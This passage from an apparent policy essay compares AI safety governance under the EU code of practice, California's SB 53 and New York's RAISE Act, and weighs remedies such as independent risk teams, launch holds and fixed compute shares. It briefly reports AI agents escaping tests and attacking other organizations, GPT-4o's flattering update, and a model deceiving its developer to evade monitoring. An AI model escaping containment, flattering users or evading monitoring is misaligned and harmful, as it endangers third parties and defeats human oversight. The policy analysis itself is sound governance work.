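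Measure 8.3 of the code lists possible signs of what it calls a healthy risk culture, including staff who can challenge decisions, anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns, and no retaliation against people who report systemic risks to the authorities. An anonymous survey would be a cheap way to find out whether the October 2026 dismissals have made OpenAI's staff afraid to speak, as the three researchers claim.

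The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Euronews (2025) reported that Meta refused to sign because it thought the code restricted innovation. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, Meta must still obey the AI Act and show by other means that it complies.

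Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, access models, order recalls and fine companies up to 3% of their yearly sales. It has used these powers cautiously. In October it asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the AI agents that broke out of tests and attacked other organizations. A spokesperson said in December that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Formal proceedings could begin that month or in January.

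Even this first case is legally uncertain. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) and *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) both report that lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies, because it exempts research and the attacks happened during testing. A case about too few staff would be harder to win. An escaped agent is an event with a date and a victim, but in a staffing case the Commission would have to prove that a company's resources weren't "appropriate" when nobody has agreed on how much is enough.

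The regulator has a maintenance problem too. When the code came out, the experts who had led the drafting of its safety chapter urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people. They had noticed that the unit's staff were always meeting urgent deadlines, so nobody had the job of watching for new developments. This is similar to the pattern Repenning and Sterman describe.

### California and New York

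California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its main duties on companies that train the largest models and have over $500 million in yearly revenue. They must publish and follow a safety framework. It must describe their internal governance, including how they make sure staff carry out the framework. The state can seek up to $1 million for a violation.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and later amendments brought it close to California's law. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, creates an oversight office within the state's financial regulator, and raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for repeat violations.

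| | EU code | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff, money and computing power | "Appropriate" amounts | No requirement | No requirement |
| Risk executive outside research and product | One way to comply | No requirement | No requirement |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Whistleblowers | Non-retaliation is a sign of healthy culture | Legal protection and an anonymous internal channel | No section of its own |

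Neither state law would stop a lab from assigning two people to work that needs seven, unless its published framework promised seven. Publishing a framework could still affect staffing indirectly. If a company publishes how often it will review its safeguards and then lacks the staff to do it, it has broken its own framework and risks a penalty. It can reduce that risk by hiring more people or, at lower cost, by promising less.

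The incident rules are also narrow. SB 53 covers catastrophic risks, such as an event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. It covers a few other dangers too, such as a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring. It probably wouldn't cover GPT-4o's flattery, Claude's bugs, Grok's images or OpenAI's decision not to call the police before Tumbler Ridge.

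SB 53's whistleblower section mainly helps employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of such incidents. An analyst who thinks her team is too small to catch fraud would probably have to rely on general employment law, which protects people who report illegal acts, but understaffing usually isn't illegal. The section does give the employees it covers some limited authority, because a warning is harder to ignore when the person who gave it can safely repeat it to the state's attorney general.

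### Reporting lines and the power to delay

Jonas Schuett, an AI governance researcher, proposed in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2023) that labs borrow a structure common in banking. Under it, the managers who build a product are responsible for its risks, a separate risk team advises and challenges them, and internal auditors tell the board whether the first two groups are doing their jobs. Measure 8.1 of the European code closely resembles this structure.

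An independent reporting line lets staff report bad news without going through the people who want to launch. But it only helps if someone classifies the news as a safety matter. The warning about GPT-4o concerned the model's tone, so a separate safety executive might never have heard about it.

The same problem affects powers held at the top of a company. In September 2024, OpenAI announced that a committee of its board could delay a launch until the company had resolved safety concerns. Seven months later it released the flattering update, which probably looked too minor for a board committee to review.

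A smaller power, held by people closer to the work, might be more useful. For example, a lab could let its testers hold any update for three days and require an executive who overrides them to write down why. If the testers held five updates a year and only one was faulty, the holds would add up to 15 days of delay. That is a modest delay for catching a problem like GPT-4o's flattery, though a hold achieves nothing unless someone uses the three days to investigate. After a year or two, the written reasons would also show how often the testers had been right.

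Supporters of integrated teams worry that a separate team learns about problems too late. A lab may be able to avoid at least some of this delay by copying Google's site reliability engineering (SRE), in which reliability engineers belong to their own organization but share a target, a hiring pool and on-call duties with developers. They can stop a launch, and they already work with the people who planned it. It is less clear whether this would work for safety, because the shared target is the hardest part to copy.

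Publishing staffing figures would be easier than protecting budgets or creating separate teams. Anthropic's September 2026 proposal on what labs should measure didn't focus on headcount, so a similar proposal could cover staffing. Journalists and job applicants could use the figures to press a lab to hire more maintenance staff. But the figures wouldn't give those staff more influence, and a lab could improve the figures overnight by changing job titles.

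### A fixed share of computing power

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues, called on companies to put at least a third of their AI research and development budgets into safety and ethical use. Anthropic's estimate for July 2026 was about 6% of research compute. Shares of money and compute aren't directly comparable, but the target is evidently far from current practice.

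A fixed share for maintenance is attractive because executives who have to justify each request separately will usually decide that this quarter's launch is more urgent. OpenAI's 20% pledge to its Superalignment team failed partly because nobody had defined it. A workable pledge would have to specify the total it is a share of, the period it covers and what counts as safety, and let an outsider check the figures.

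The strongest objection is that a fixed share rewards spending instead of results. Suppose one lab uses 20% of its compute for safety and takes twelve weeks to replace a worn-out test, while another uses 8% and takes four. Under a 20% rule, the first lab would pass and the second would fail. Du Pont would have met such a rule in 1991, despite its breakdowns. Labs would also have an incentive to relabel other work as safety, for example by counting all post-training.

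Reserving a share of compute for maintenance would also help with only some of the work. It would help teams that need chips to rerun tests on old models or monitor agents in training, but not an overworked reviewer, who needs colleagues. Google's limit on toil avoids this problem by protecting people's hours. A lab that wanted to protect compute as well could set aside a reserve that its testing teams can use without asking the executives in charge of the next launch, and set its size based on the backlog of overdue tests.
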